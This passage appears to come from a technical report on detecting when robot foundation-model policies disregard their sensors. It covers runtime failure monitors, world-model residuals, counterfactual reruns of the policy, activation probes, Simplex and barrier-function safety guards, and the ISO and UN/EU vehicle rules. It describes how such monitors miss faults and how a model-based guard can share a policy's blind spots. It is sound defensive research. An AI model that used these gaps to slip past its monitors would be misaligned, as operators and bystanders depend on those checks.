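So far, disregard of a sensor can be only partly detected while the robot is working. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a machine while it works and can raise an alarm or trigger a safe stop. In recent tests, the best monitors detected most failed attempts within seconds, but they look for failure of any kind rather than disregard of a sensor specifically. Policy B from the cup example, which always reaches for the 40-centimetre mark, disregards its camera on every run but fails only when someone moves the cup, so most of the time there is no failure to detect. To detect the disregard itself, a monitor has to run the policy on altered images alongside the real ones, and the results are easy to misread.

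### What carries over from classical monitoring

| Classical method | With a foundation model in control | Would it flag policy B? |
|---|---|---|
| Range, rate and staleness checks | Work as before | No, because the camera works |
| Duplicate sensors | Work as before, though comparing two camera views takes image processing | No |
| Residual test, such as the Kalman filter's | Needs a second model that predicts the next image | Perhaps, once the gripper closes on nothing |
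| Known signal added to the commands | Works if the camera shows the movement | No |
| Looking up the gain | No equivalent, but running the policy twice gives a rough estimate | Yes, if the cup is somewhere unusual or the monitor edits the image |
| Fault injection | Works before deployment; during operation, only on a copy of the policy that does not move the arm | Yes, if the false image moves the cup |

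Simple checks on the sensor are still needed because a policy can behave normally at first after a fault. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, froze the wrist camera's picture in simulated trials of π0.5 and GR00T. For the first 20 control steps, or about one second, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a live camera. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were unrelated. GR00T drove at least one joint past its speed limit in 82% of these episodes, compared with 3.3% when the picture went black instead. A program that looks for identical frames could have detected the freeze well before the commands went wrong.

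Task success can also hide a fault. On a real arm, π0.5 completed nine of ten trials with the scene camera blacked out, but in two of those nine the arm touched something it should not have.

### Predicting the next image

For a residual test, researchers train a second network, called a world model, to predict what the cameras will show next. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built one for surgical robots whose policies learn by imitation but are not VLAs. Their monitor compresses each image into about 2,000 numbers. The world model uses the last four compressed images and the next four commands to estimate which images are likely four steps later. After those four steps, the monitor scores how unlikely the real image is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

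The researchers set the threshold at the highest score in 19 successful runs. If conditions stay the same, a twentieth successful run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so its score exceeds the other 19 only one time in twenty. This technique, called conformal prediction, limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs and requires no recordings of failures.

Using the wrist camera, the monitor caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful ones. The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Using a fixed camera, the monitor caught only 46.2% of failures, probably because that camera shows less of what happens at the instrument's tip.

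The choice of score matters as much as the choice of camera. When the researchers used the plain distance between the real image and a single predicted one, the same world model detected only 19.7% of failures from the wrist camera. Tissue can fold in several ways after the same pull, so the real image can differ greatly from any one prediction even when nothing has gone wrong. The better score accounts for this variation, much as the Kalman filter's test divides a disagreement by its expected variance.

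Giving the monitor the commands helps most when a camera freezes. With them, it caught ten of ten freezes on the fixed camera and nine of ten on the wrist camera. Without them, it caught two of ten on each, because a still picture is suspicious only if the controller has told the arm to move. Even with the commands, the wrist-camera alarm took 1.7 seconds on average, and Huang and colleagues accept that a dedicated check may be enough for this fault.

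Researchers disagree about whether a world model's uncertainty makes a good alarm. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in data-centre cables. Uncertainty detected 95.1% of failures and prediction error detected 87.5%, each with about 12% false alarms. But the test set contained only nine failed and seven successful runs. When Huang and colleagues adapted the uncertainty score to their own model, it detected 4.1% of failures from the wrist camera. They measured uncertainty differently, by comparing 16 sampled predictions, which may explain part of the gap.

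World-model monitors also need retraining for new conditions. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a world model's predictions. The average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs was 94% for tasks of about 250 steps and 78% for household tasks of more than 8,500. A detector trained on one policy's runs scored 52% on another's, close to chance, although a detector trained on the second policy's runs scored 82% on the first's.

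*ActFovea* (2026) is a lighter alternative that needs no learned world model. It uses the joint angles and the command to calculate how the gripper should move across the camera image, then compares that with the movement the camera shows.

All these residuals can miss neglect because, like the watermark described earlier, they test only the path from command to camera. Suppose the cup stands at 60 centimetres and policy B reaches for 40. The world model receives the command as well as the images, so a good one predicts a hand arriving at an empty spot. The camera then shows exactly that, and the residual is small. A monitor trained only on successful runs may still raise an alarm, because none of those runs included a hand closing on nothing. But it would be reacting to an unfamiliar scene, and a more accurate world model would make the alarm less likely.

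*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses the residual to correct the world model's later predictions, as a Kalman filter does. This reduced prediction error by up to 76.4%. A monitor that used such corrections might also adjust to a slowly growing sensor error, as a Kalman filter can.

### Running the policy twice

A monitor can test whether an input, such as the camera image, affects the robot's commands by running the policy twice at the same moment, once on the real inputs and once with that input removed or changed. Both runs use the same random noise, and only the action computed from the real inputs goes to the motors. If the two actions differ, the input had an effect.

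Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, applied this comparison to the instruction. With an empty instruction, all six models they tested began to move in every simulated episode, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. The researchers then added a gate that, at the start of each episode, computes one sequence of actions with the given instruction and one with an empty instruction. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers set from the model's ordinary random variation, the arm holds still. For inputs that named no task, such as "do something", the gate held the arm still in five of the six models.

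But a robot should refuse some instructions even though they affect its actions. Without the gate, two GR00T models given impossible instructions completed some other task in 61% to 73% of episodes. The gate would probably let many of these instructions through, because they do change the action.

For a camera, the monitor could erase the target from the image. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* already does this to correct actions, using one program to track the object from frame to frame and another to paint background over it. The table shows where policies A and B would aim, in centimetres along the tabletop, assuming that policy A, which normally follows the camera, aims for the usual place when it finds no cup.

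| Cup's real position | Policy | Real image | Cup erased | Cup redrawn 10 cm further along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | A | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| 60 | B | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With the cup at 40, erasing it changes neither policy's action. So an unchanged action may mean either that the policy neglects the camera or that the camera confirmed what the policy already expected. The Kalman filter has the same ambiguity, because its correction, K(z − x⁻), is zero whenever the reading z equals the prediction x⁻, whatever the gain K.

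An independent measurement can distinguish between the two explanations. If a depth sensor or a separate object detector locates the cup at 60, the image differs from what the policy expected, and an action that doesn't account for the difference is a fault. The policy may have misread the image rather than disregarded it, but the arm is moving to the wrong place in both cases. The monitor can also run the policy a third time with the cup redrawn elsewhere in the image, as in the last column. This works even when the cup is in its usual place, and it gives the response ratio directly, which is 1 for policy A and 0 for policy B.

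A changed action is also ambiguous, because a missing or wrong image can disturb the policy. When Lin and colleagues removed the image from an ordinary VLA, the share of movements in the instructed direction fell from 98% to 63%, although the instruction alone specified the direction. With an unrelated image, the share fell to 66%. Redrawing the cup is a better test because the tester can predict how the action should change.

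Comparing the final actions is also more reliable than comparing activity inside the network. *STAR* (2026) masked the relevant parts of the image and measured how far π0.5's internal representation of the action shifted. The shift grew through the middle layers and shrank in the late ones, so a monitor that read the middle layers could overstate the camera's influence on the arm.

The best times to make the comparison are before the arm starts moving and just before the gripper closes, when the image adds the most information. Evidence can also build up over a working day without extra runs. If a separate detector logs the cup in many different places over 200 pickup attempts and the arm's reach never changes to match, the policy is not using the cup's position.

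### Detectors that read the policy's internal activity

Other monitors look for signs of failure in the policy's activations. A developer records the activations during successful and failed runs, then trains a small network to distinguish the two kinds of run. During operation, the network gives each new step a failure score. *SAFE* (2025) found that when π0-FAST failed at different tasks, its activations moved into the same region, a "failure zone". This suggests that a detector could work on tasks it wasn't trained on. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) proposes that activations also contain signs of failure that don't appear in the images or actions.

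Guarantees for failure detectors are still weak on new tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained its detector on the part of each run just before the failure, which improved early detection by up to 30% over the best competing learned detector at the same false-alarm rate. The paper also gives limits on missed failures and false alarms, but on unseen tasks these limits held in at most 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for competing methods.

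Recording failures is costly, so some detectors learn without them. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how unusual the last layer's activations are and how well successive action chunks agree where they overlap. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 91% of the time. The figure was 79% for individual moments, so it is better at recognising a failed run than at finding when the run went wrong.

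Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, compared several signals under the same stopping rule. Their own monitor tracks how much of the policy's attention falls on the objects named in the instruction and compares the pattern with a successful run. The table gives the share of failed episodes that each signal stopped, with false stops in 3% to 5% of successful ones:

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
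|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to named objects, compared with a successful run | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Detector trained on activations from failed and successful runs | 73% | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| Agreement between successive action chunks | – | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| Uncertainty in the policy's actions | 15% | – | 60% | 91% |

π0.5 failed only 11 times and OpenVLA-OFT only 15, so small differences in those columns mean little. The attention monitor is also slow. It ignores the first two seconds and then waits for three seconds of deviation, so it cannot stop the arm before the fifth second. Its median stops came 5 to 12 seconds into 20-second episodes. This saves wasted time but would often come too late to prevent a collision.

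In most of the failures that the attention monitor missed, the policy attended to the right object and then failed to grasp it. The monitor might also miss the conflict that Zhang and colleagues found in π0.5, whose attention followed a moved object while the arm went to the object's old position. The monitor weights attention by its influence on the action, which may help, but it was tested only with objects in fixed positions. Detectors that read activations have a similar problem. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that a changed instruction could alter a policy's intermediate action predictions without controlling what the robot did.

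Agreement between action chunks is an even worse test for disregard of a sensor, because policy B's plans would agree perfectly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* therefore adds a vision-language model that checks the video for lack of progress. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar monitor with a general-purpose model, it caught only about a fifth of failures and raised false alarms in 12.5% to 16.2% of successful runs.

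Some sensor faults do not cause a robot to fail its task. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), policies still succeeded 93% of the time when noise was added to the joint angles they received. They apparently relied on their cameras instead. A failure detector would not have revealed that the joint angles were corrupted or that the policies were making little use of them.

### Does the sensor contain the information?

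A robot that doesn't change its action has disregarded a sensor only if the sensor supplied relevant information. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, measured what a robot's sensors reveal about why it failed. The cause of a real failure is often unknown, so they created failures in simulation, 2,200 of each of three kinds. They made grasps fail by weakening the grip or making the object heavier or slippery. They made the robot fail to find an object by hiding it, removing it, dimming the light or referring to it by an unknown name. They made placement fail by closing the container, filling it or moving it out of reach.

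They then trained classifiers to identify the cause from one sensor's data. A classifier can score well by exploiting some accident of the simulation, so they accepted a score only if it passed a three-part audit:

- **Shuffle check.** They retrained the classifier with the causes randomly reassigned. Its accuracy had to fall to chance, since anything higher would mean the answers were leaking into the data.
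- **Transfer check.** They tested it with camera angles and scene appearances absent from training. It could lose no more than a quarter of its margin above chance.
- **Separation check.** They took training and test examples from different simulation runs, so that near-copies could not appear in both.

For grasp failures, force and gripper data identified the cause with 98.6% accuracy, while the best image classifier reached 54.5%. Always guessing the most common cause would score 34.7%. For objects the robot could not find, accuracy from images was 91.0%, falling to 81.3% from new camera angles. This was a loss of about 16% of the margin above chance, so the score passed. For placement failures, accuracy from images fell from 99.8% to 60.5% from new angles, a loss of about 65% of the margin. One of the causes moved the container, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared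 in the picture.

A single classifier that passes the audit proves that the information is there, but proving that it is absent would mean ruling out every possible classifier. This helps investigators, because showing that a policy disregarded a sensor requires proving only the easier claim, that the information was there, along with evidence that the policy did not use it. Pathak and Krishna tried five classifier designs on images of failed grasps, including a large pretrained vision network and a video model, and accuracy levelled off at about 55%. They call this a plateau and do not claim it as a limit. The contrast between the sensors is partly a result of the simulation, since grip force and friction are invisible in its images. A real camera might also show an arm sagging under a heavy load, which the simulator did not draw.

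The study measured what information the sensor readings contain, but not whether a robot policy uses it. To show that a policy neglects the camera, an engineer would need both an audited classifier showing that the relevant fact can be read from the image and a test showing that the robot's action stays the same when the image is altered to change that fact.

### What monitoring costs, and what an alarm should do

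A fast model such as π0 has time to run its policy a second or even a third time, because it can compute several decisions in the half-second it may go between readings. The model in *Unifying Perception and Action* (2025) takes about two seconds per decision on a high-end consumer graphics card, and about three with communication. A second run on the same card would raise the total to about five seconds. A monitor could instead use a second processor or check only some decisions. Ward and colleagues ran their world model more than nine times a second, but on a data-centre processor that few robots could carry.

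False alarms also waste time. If 20 of a robot's 1,000 daily attempts fail, a monitor with the rates that Huang and colleagues reported would catch 19 of the failures and stop about 25 attempts that would have succeeded.

An alarm's value therefore depends on what the robot does next, and *RESCUE* (2026) argues for evaluating monitors together with the interventions they trigger. Repairing a fault automatically is not always safer than stopping the robot. When Suh and colleagues replaced a failed camera's data inside the network, task success rose in some conditions, but the arm sometimes hit or disturbed more objects.

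Pathak and Krishna turn the choice after a failure into a calculation. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question to a person costs 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% and a wrong one 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

acting = 11 − 10p

asking = 6 − 1.5p

so asking is cheaper when p is below about 0.59. The robot can also consult another sensor for 0.5 units. One vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, diagnosed 31% of failed grasps from images and 51% when it also received the force data as text. Acting on the images alone would cost it about 7.9 units, consulting the force data 6.4 and asking 5.5. If a question cost 6 units instead of 3, consulting the force data would be cheapest.

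The probability p has to come from staged failures before deployment, because the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Even their refusals to answer could depend on the order of the options. Qwen chose "cannot be determined" for every failed grasp when that option came last, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it came first.

When the alarm indicates that the policy is neglecting a camera, another attempt with the same policy will probably fail in the same way, because the policy still neglects that camera. More data from the camera will not help either. The robot should stop, then hand the task to a person or to a simpler controller that moves to the position reported by a separate detector.

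## Does a separate safety system make the question unnecessary?

A separate safety system makes the question unnecessary for some harms but not for others. In this arrangement, the policy only proposes actions, and a simpler system with its own sensors can slow, alter or stop them. Engineers can verify the simpler system without understanding the policy. If it works, the robot can't hit a person hard, whether or not the policy uses its camera. But the safety system can only prevent harms it can measure, and it needs a safe action to fall back on. For example, a robot that pours hot water where a cup used to be may stay within every limit on speed, distance and force.

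### A simple controller that guards a complex one

The idea goes back to Simplex, a software design for factories whose operators were afraid to upgrade their control programs. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, explain why voting among identical computers doesn't help with this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new software and nothing improves. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the whole system fails. Simplex instead allows controllers to give different outputs, as long as they all meet the same safety requirements.

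Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a verified but slow sorting program and a fast one that nobody can verify. The computer runs the fast program and checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the check fails or time runs out, the computer uses the slow program's result.

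A motor command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a single command is correct. Simplex therefore rejects a command if it would lead to a state from which the simple controller might be unable to recover. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

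Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the design allows for. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one while gaining the features of the other.

### Changing a command as little as possible

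Simplex switches from one controller to another. A safety filter makes smaller corrections, often with a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the machine is from danger. The machine is safe while h is zero or more. The condition, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives it for a simple choice of the function on the right, is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it must shrink. A machine that starts safe and always meets this condition stays safe. At each moment, the filter selects the command closest to the policy's proposal among those that meet the condition. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that such a filter works with any proposed command, so the proposals could come from a VLA.

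Suppose a robot on wheels moves at speed v towards a person standing at distance d, and can brake at a rate of at most b. It needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the margin is

h = d − v²/(2b)

If u is the robot's acceleration towards the person, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/b), and the condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

In the table, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, and has an α of 2 per second. The policy has not detected the person and commands an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared.

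| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 1.5 m/s² | Passes the command unchanged |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 0 | Holds the speed steady |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | −1.0 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 0.2 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | Brakes fully |
| 0.1 m | −0.1 m | −3.0 m/s² | Cannot meet the condition |

Distance alone would not work as the margin here. It changes at a rate of −v, and no acceleration command can alter that rate instantly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the command has to appear in the condition, which is why h includes the stopping distance.

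In the last row, the condition requires harder braking than the robot can produce. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for when safety limits and motor limits conflict in this way. The filter in the example would never let the robot drive itself into that position, but the robot could still end up there if the person stepped forward, the floor was slippery or the distance reading arrived late. The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the machine and the distance measurement are.

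### How factories certify the guard

In factories, the safety sensor is often a laser scanner, a form of lidar that sweeps the area around the robot. If someone enters that area, a safety circuit slows or stops the robot. The IEC 61496 standards cover such sensors. ISO 13849 assigns a performance level from a to e to the whole chain, from the sensor to the switches that cut the motors' power. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Designers often combine level d with a Category 3 layout, in which no single fault can disable the protection.

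ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, used to require both. The 2025 edition no longer requires Category 3 if the failure rate is low enough, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by KEBA, which makes robot controls. The new edition also creates a class for very weak robots, which usually need only level b, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

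The standard offers two main ways to protect people who work next to a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop in time:

d = w(T + v/b) + vT + v²/(2b) + C

Here w is the person's walking speed, T is the system's reaction time and C is a fixed allowance. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops, and the next two are how far the robot travels while reacting and braking. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a braking deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a fixed allowance of 0.25 metres for a real arm. With these values, the arm may approach a person 1.5 metres away at up to 1.0 metre per second. The limit falls to 0.56 metres per second at 1 metre and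 to almost zero at half a metre.

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press. ISO/TS 15066, now part of ISO 10218, set limits of 140 newtons for clamping a hand and 65 newtons for the face.

None of these calculations includes the policy, but they were made for factories. The scope of ISO 10218-1:2025, as reproduced in Genorma's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), excludes healthcare, service and household robots. ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots and addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, according to *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

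### Prototypes for less predictable robots

The ordinary separation rule can make a robot very slow. In Parma and colleagues' simulation of an arm sharing its space with a person, the arm completed 41 laps of its route in 15,000 seconds under that rule. A barrier-function filter raised this to 994 laps, but the arm swerved further from its planned path. A second version of the filter can also slow the arm along its path and limits how far it may swerve. It cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm. When no command meets the safety condition, the arm brakes as hard as it can. The arm followed a fixed pick-and-place route, so these experiments did not test how well a learned policy works with such a filter.

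Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a guard from two cheap computers that use cameras to detect people. The design is intended to meet level d and Category 3. A language model helps engineers draft the distance rule from the text of the standard, but it is not involved in the decision to stop. Either computer can protect a person if the other fails, but if both run the same vision network, both may miss the same person.

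Tsai and colleagues cite two designs for robots run by foundation models. One converts every action the model proposes into an action from a safe set. The other, FEARL, pairs the large model with a small safety module that has its own sensor inputs.

### Where a limit on harm is enough

Sha's example of a hospital pump is a good argument for relying on the guard. After surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify that the patient won't press it far too often, but the pump can still keep the patient safe by limiting the dose.

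The same reasoning applies to a VLA, which is also hard to verify. Policy B from the cup example reaches for the 40-centimetre mark even when the cup is elsewhere. If a person's hand is at that mark, a working guard slows or stops the arm, and nobody needs to know what the policy attended to. The guard must respond to its own sensor, but an engineer can work out that response from a formula, as with the speed limits above.

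In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues for "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

### What distances and forces leave out

The pump can prevent an overdose because it measures the dose, but if a nurse loads the wrong drug, the pump will still deliver it in a safe volume. Similarly, a robot that ignores the label on a bottle can hand over the wrong medicine as gently as the right one, and a scanner would detect nothing unusual.

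Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of a robot pouring hot water into a mug or onto someone's hand. A force limit applies equally to both, and a separation rule strict enough to protect the hand would also stop the robot from serving anyone at close range. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher, but the cord drags it off the table.

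Engineers can add a separate check for a particular hazard. A medicine robot's gripper could stay locked until a barcode reader confirms that the code matches the prescription. A scale on the table could confirm that a cup is there before the robot pours. Such checks would be about as easy to verify as a laser scanner, but somebody has to think of each hazard in advance. Listing every hazard is realistic for a robot with ten tasks. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider a complete list infeasible for a robot with open-ended tasks.

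A guard could instead work out its limits from the scene. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, which needs no map or prepared list of rules. It infers rules from camera images and turns them into boundaries that a filter can enforce. Tsai and colleagues report that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. The question of whether an output rests on the camera images therefore applies to the guard as well. General-purpose models are not yet good replacements for a scanner either. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026), the best model scored 56% on a test of recognising collisions,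 and a human expert scored 74%.

### When stopping is the dangerous action

Unlike a factory arm, a car in traffic can't always stop safely. Suppose a guard's false alarm makes a car travelling at 30 metres per second brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver 30 metres behind, at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car will hit the first while going about 38 kilometres per hour faster.

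A safe stop also depends on what the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which an arm holding a container of water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. The gentler stop has to start earlier, so the safety system needs information about the water before anyone steps into the arm's path.

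If a safety stop cuts power to a humanoid, the robot falls over, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. The British standards body BSI points out that existing standards leave a gap for industrial robots that balance, because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. ISO lists a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft.

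A Simplex fallback can do something other than stop the machine. On the Boeing 777, it flies the aircraft in a different way. But a car's fallback might have to find the hard shoulder, and a humanoid robot's might have to put down a pan and kneel. Such fallbacks need to perceive much more than a distance, which makes them harder to verify.

### The 2026 debate over guardrails

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for a guard with several separate parts. Monitors assess the robot's perception, plans and commands. A "decision gate" can reject a plan, such as one to hand someone a knife dangerously, and an "action gate" limits the robot's movements. The policy must not be able to bypass either gate. The main rival view, as they describe it, is that developers should train safety into the model.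 They reply that a well-trained model can still fail in an unfamiliar situation, and then nothing outside it would block the action.

The gates also need to cooperate. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, the decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep it 1 metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3, at a lower speed and by another route.

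Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also favour layers of protection in *Beyond alignment*, but they count the model as one of the layers. Penn Engineering's summary of the paper lists explicit rules for the model, checks at several stages and training data about safety. Hamed Hassani, a co-author, says that "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". Barez is also a co-author, so it is possible to want both a brake that works independently of the model and a better model.

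Sinha and colleagues give guardrails a smaller role, as a final layer after safety work on data, training and hardware. They warn that dividing a robot into modules can itself cause unsafe behaviour that no module would produce alone, because the modules' timing or representations may not match. Tsai and colleagues would judge the whole system by whether a protection lasts from the request to the physical result. A planner, a monitor and a controller can each work as designed and still fail together if all three rely on the same outdated information about the room.

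*Initiation Safety* (2026) adds a check on whether the robot should approach, reach or speak at all. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, is the most critical of current practice. It describes collision avoidance as a solved problem and the model's decisions as almost unguarded, but accepts that the case for a guard outside the model would weaken if safety trained into the model proved robust in the field.

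These are mostly position papers. None compares the rival designs on the same robot, and none argues that limits on distance and force are enough for a household robot. Their practical disagreement is about how far to trust a guard that is itself a foundation model. Kim and colleagues concede that such a guard may share training data with the policy and fail in the same situations. If a policy makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of attempts and the guard misses 5% of dangerous mistakes, a dangerous mistake gets past the guard in one attempt in 1,000. If a shared blind spot makes the guard miss half of this policy's mistakes, the figure is one in 100. A developer has to test the guard on the mistakes this particular policy makes, because testing the two separately won't show which figure applies.

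## What do today's laws and standards require?

Today's laws and standards mostly require evidence that a machine behaves safely, and let the manufacturer decide whether to show that its actions depend on its sensors. A 2026 EU regulation on self-parking cars comes closest to requiring a test of this dependence. Testers place an object in the car's path and check that the car stops, then remove the object and check that the car continues. An older EU rule requires manufacturers to describe how each sensed variable affects the vehicle's behaviour, but even an accurate description of the design can be wrong about the trained network.

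### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both on automated driving systems. It adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before it goes on sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

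UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the driving system's life. It must show that its test methods, including simulation, are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

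The central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. The law firm Sidley's commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March, said they rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, welcomed the emphasis on what a system must accomplish.

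A manufacturer could therefore include a counterfactual test in its safety case, such as inserting a stationary car into a scene and measuring how the plan changes. But it could also rely on crash counts. Driving 3 million kilometres without hitting a stationary vehicle would show with 95% confidence that such crashes happen less than once per million kilometres on similar roads. A model that makes little use of its camera images might achieve this where stopped vehicles are rare, then fail when the company expands to a city where they are common.

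A separate guidance document will explain what evidence the clauses require. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes it as covering normal, critical and failure situations, the credibility of simulations, and tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). These summaries mention no test of whether an action depends on a particular sensor, but they are too brief to show what each clause requires about sensor faults or poor visibility.

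The drafters considered AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper that two industry associations submitted in December 2025 on clarifying the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence". But the drafters left driving systems that consist of a single AI model for a second phase of work. In October 2026, Japan proposed starting that phase by identifying the problems, including the lack of transparency in such a model's decisions and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Any requirements specific to these models would come later, and the group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to the site's summary of a British paper, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

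Another UN paper, on AI in vehicles, describes the principle that a retrained model in a regulated safety system counts as a new version and needs fresh validation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Retraining could change how much a model uses its camera even if its driving score stays the same, so earlier evidence that the model depends on its camera would not automatically apply to the new version.

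Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

### What the EU requires of driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, on a set route or in a car park, so it doesn't cover driver assistance such as Tesla's supervised system. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's documents and then tests the vehicle.

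The documents must list every input and sensed variable and its working range, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS [automated driving system] behaviour". This works well for a classical controller, because an engineer can state how a radar's distance reading sets the braking. For an end-to-end model, the manufacturer might write that the front camera detects pedestrians so the car can brake for them. Someone could have written the same about AutoVLA, even though seeing a pedestrian hardly made its plans safer.

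The authority can check such a sentence. Under the regulation, it must test that the system operates as the documents describe, and request tests on specific points raised in its assessment. A sceptical assessor could therefore compare otherwise identical runs with and without a pedestrian dummy. But the clause on sensed variables does not itself require this comparison, and an assessor could accept a plausible description without it.

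Several other clauses deal with faulty sensors and poor visibility. The vehicle must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still drive. The authority simulates faults in individual units to check how the vehicle responds. The vehicle must also recognise conditions such as fog, rain and low light, and stop safely when they exceed what its designers allowed for. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's system fails to recognise when its view is poor.

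The regulation also requires "adequate robustness" of perception against sensor malfunctions and bad weather. A test that only adds noise to the camera image could favor a system that ignores the camera, because the noise wouldn't affect its behavior.

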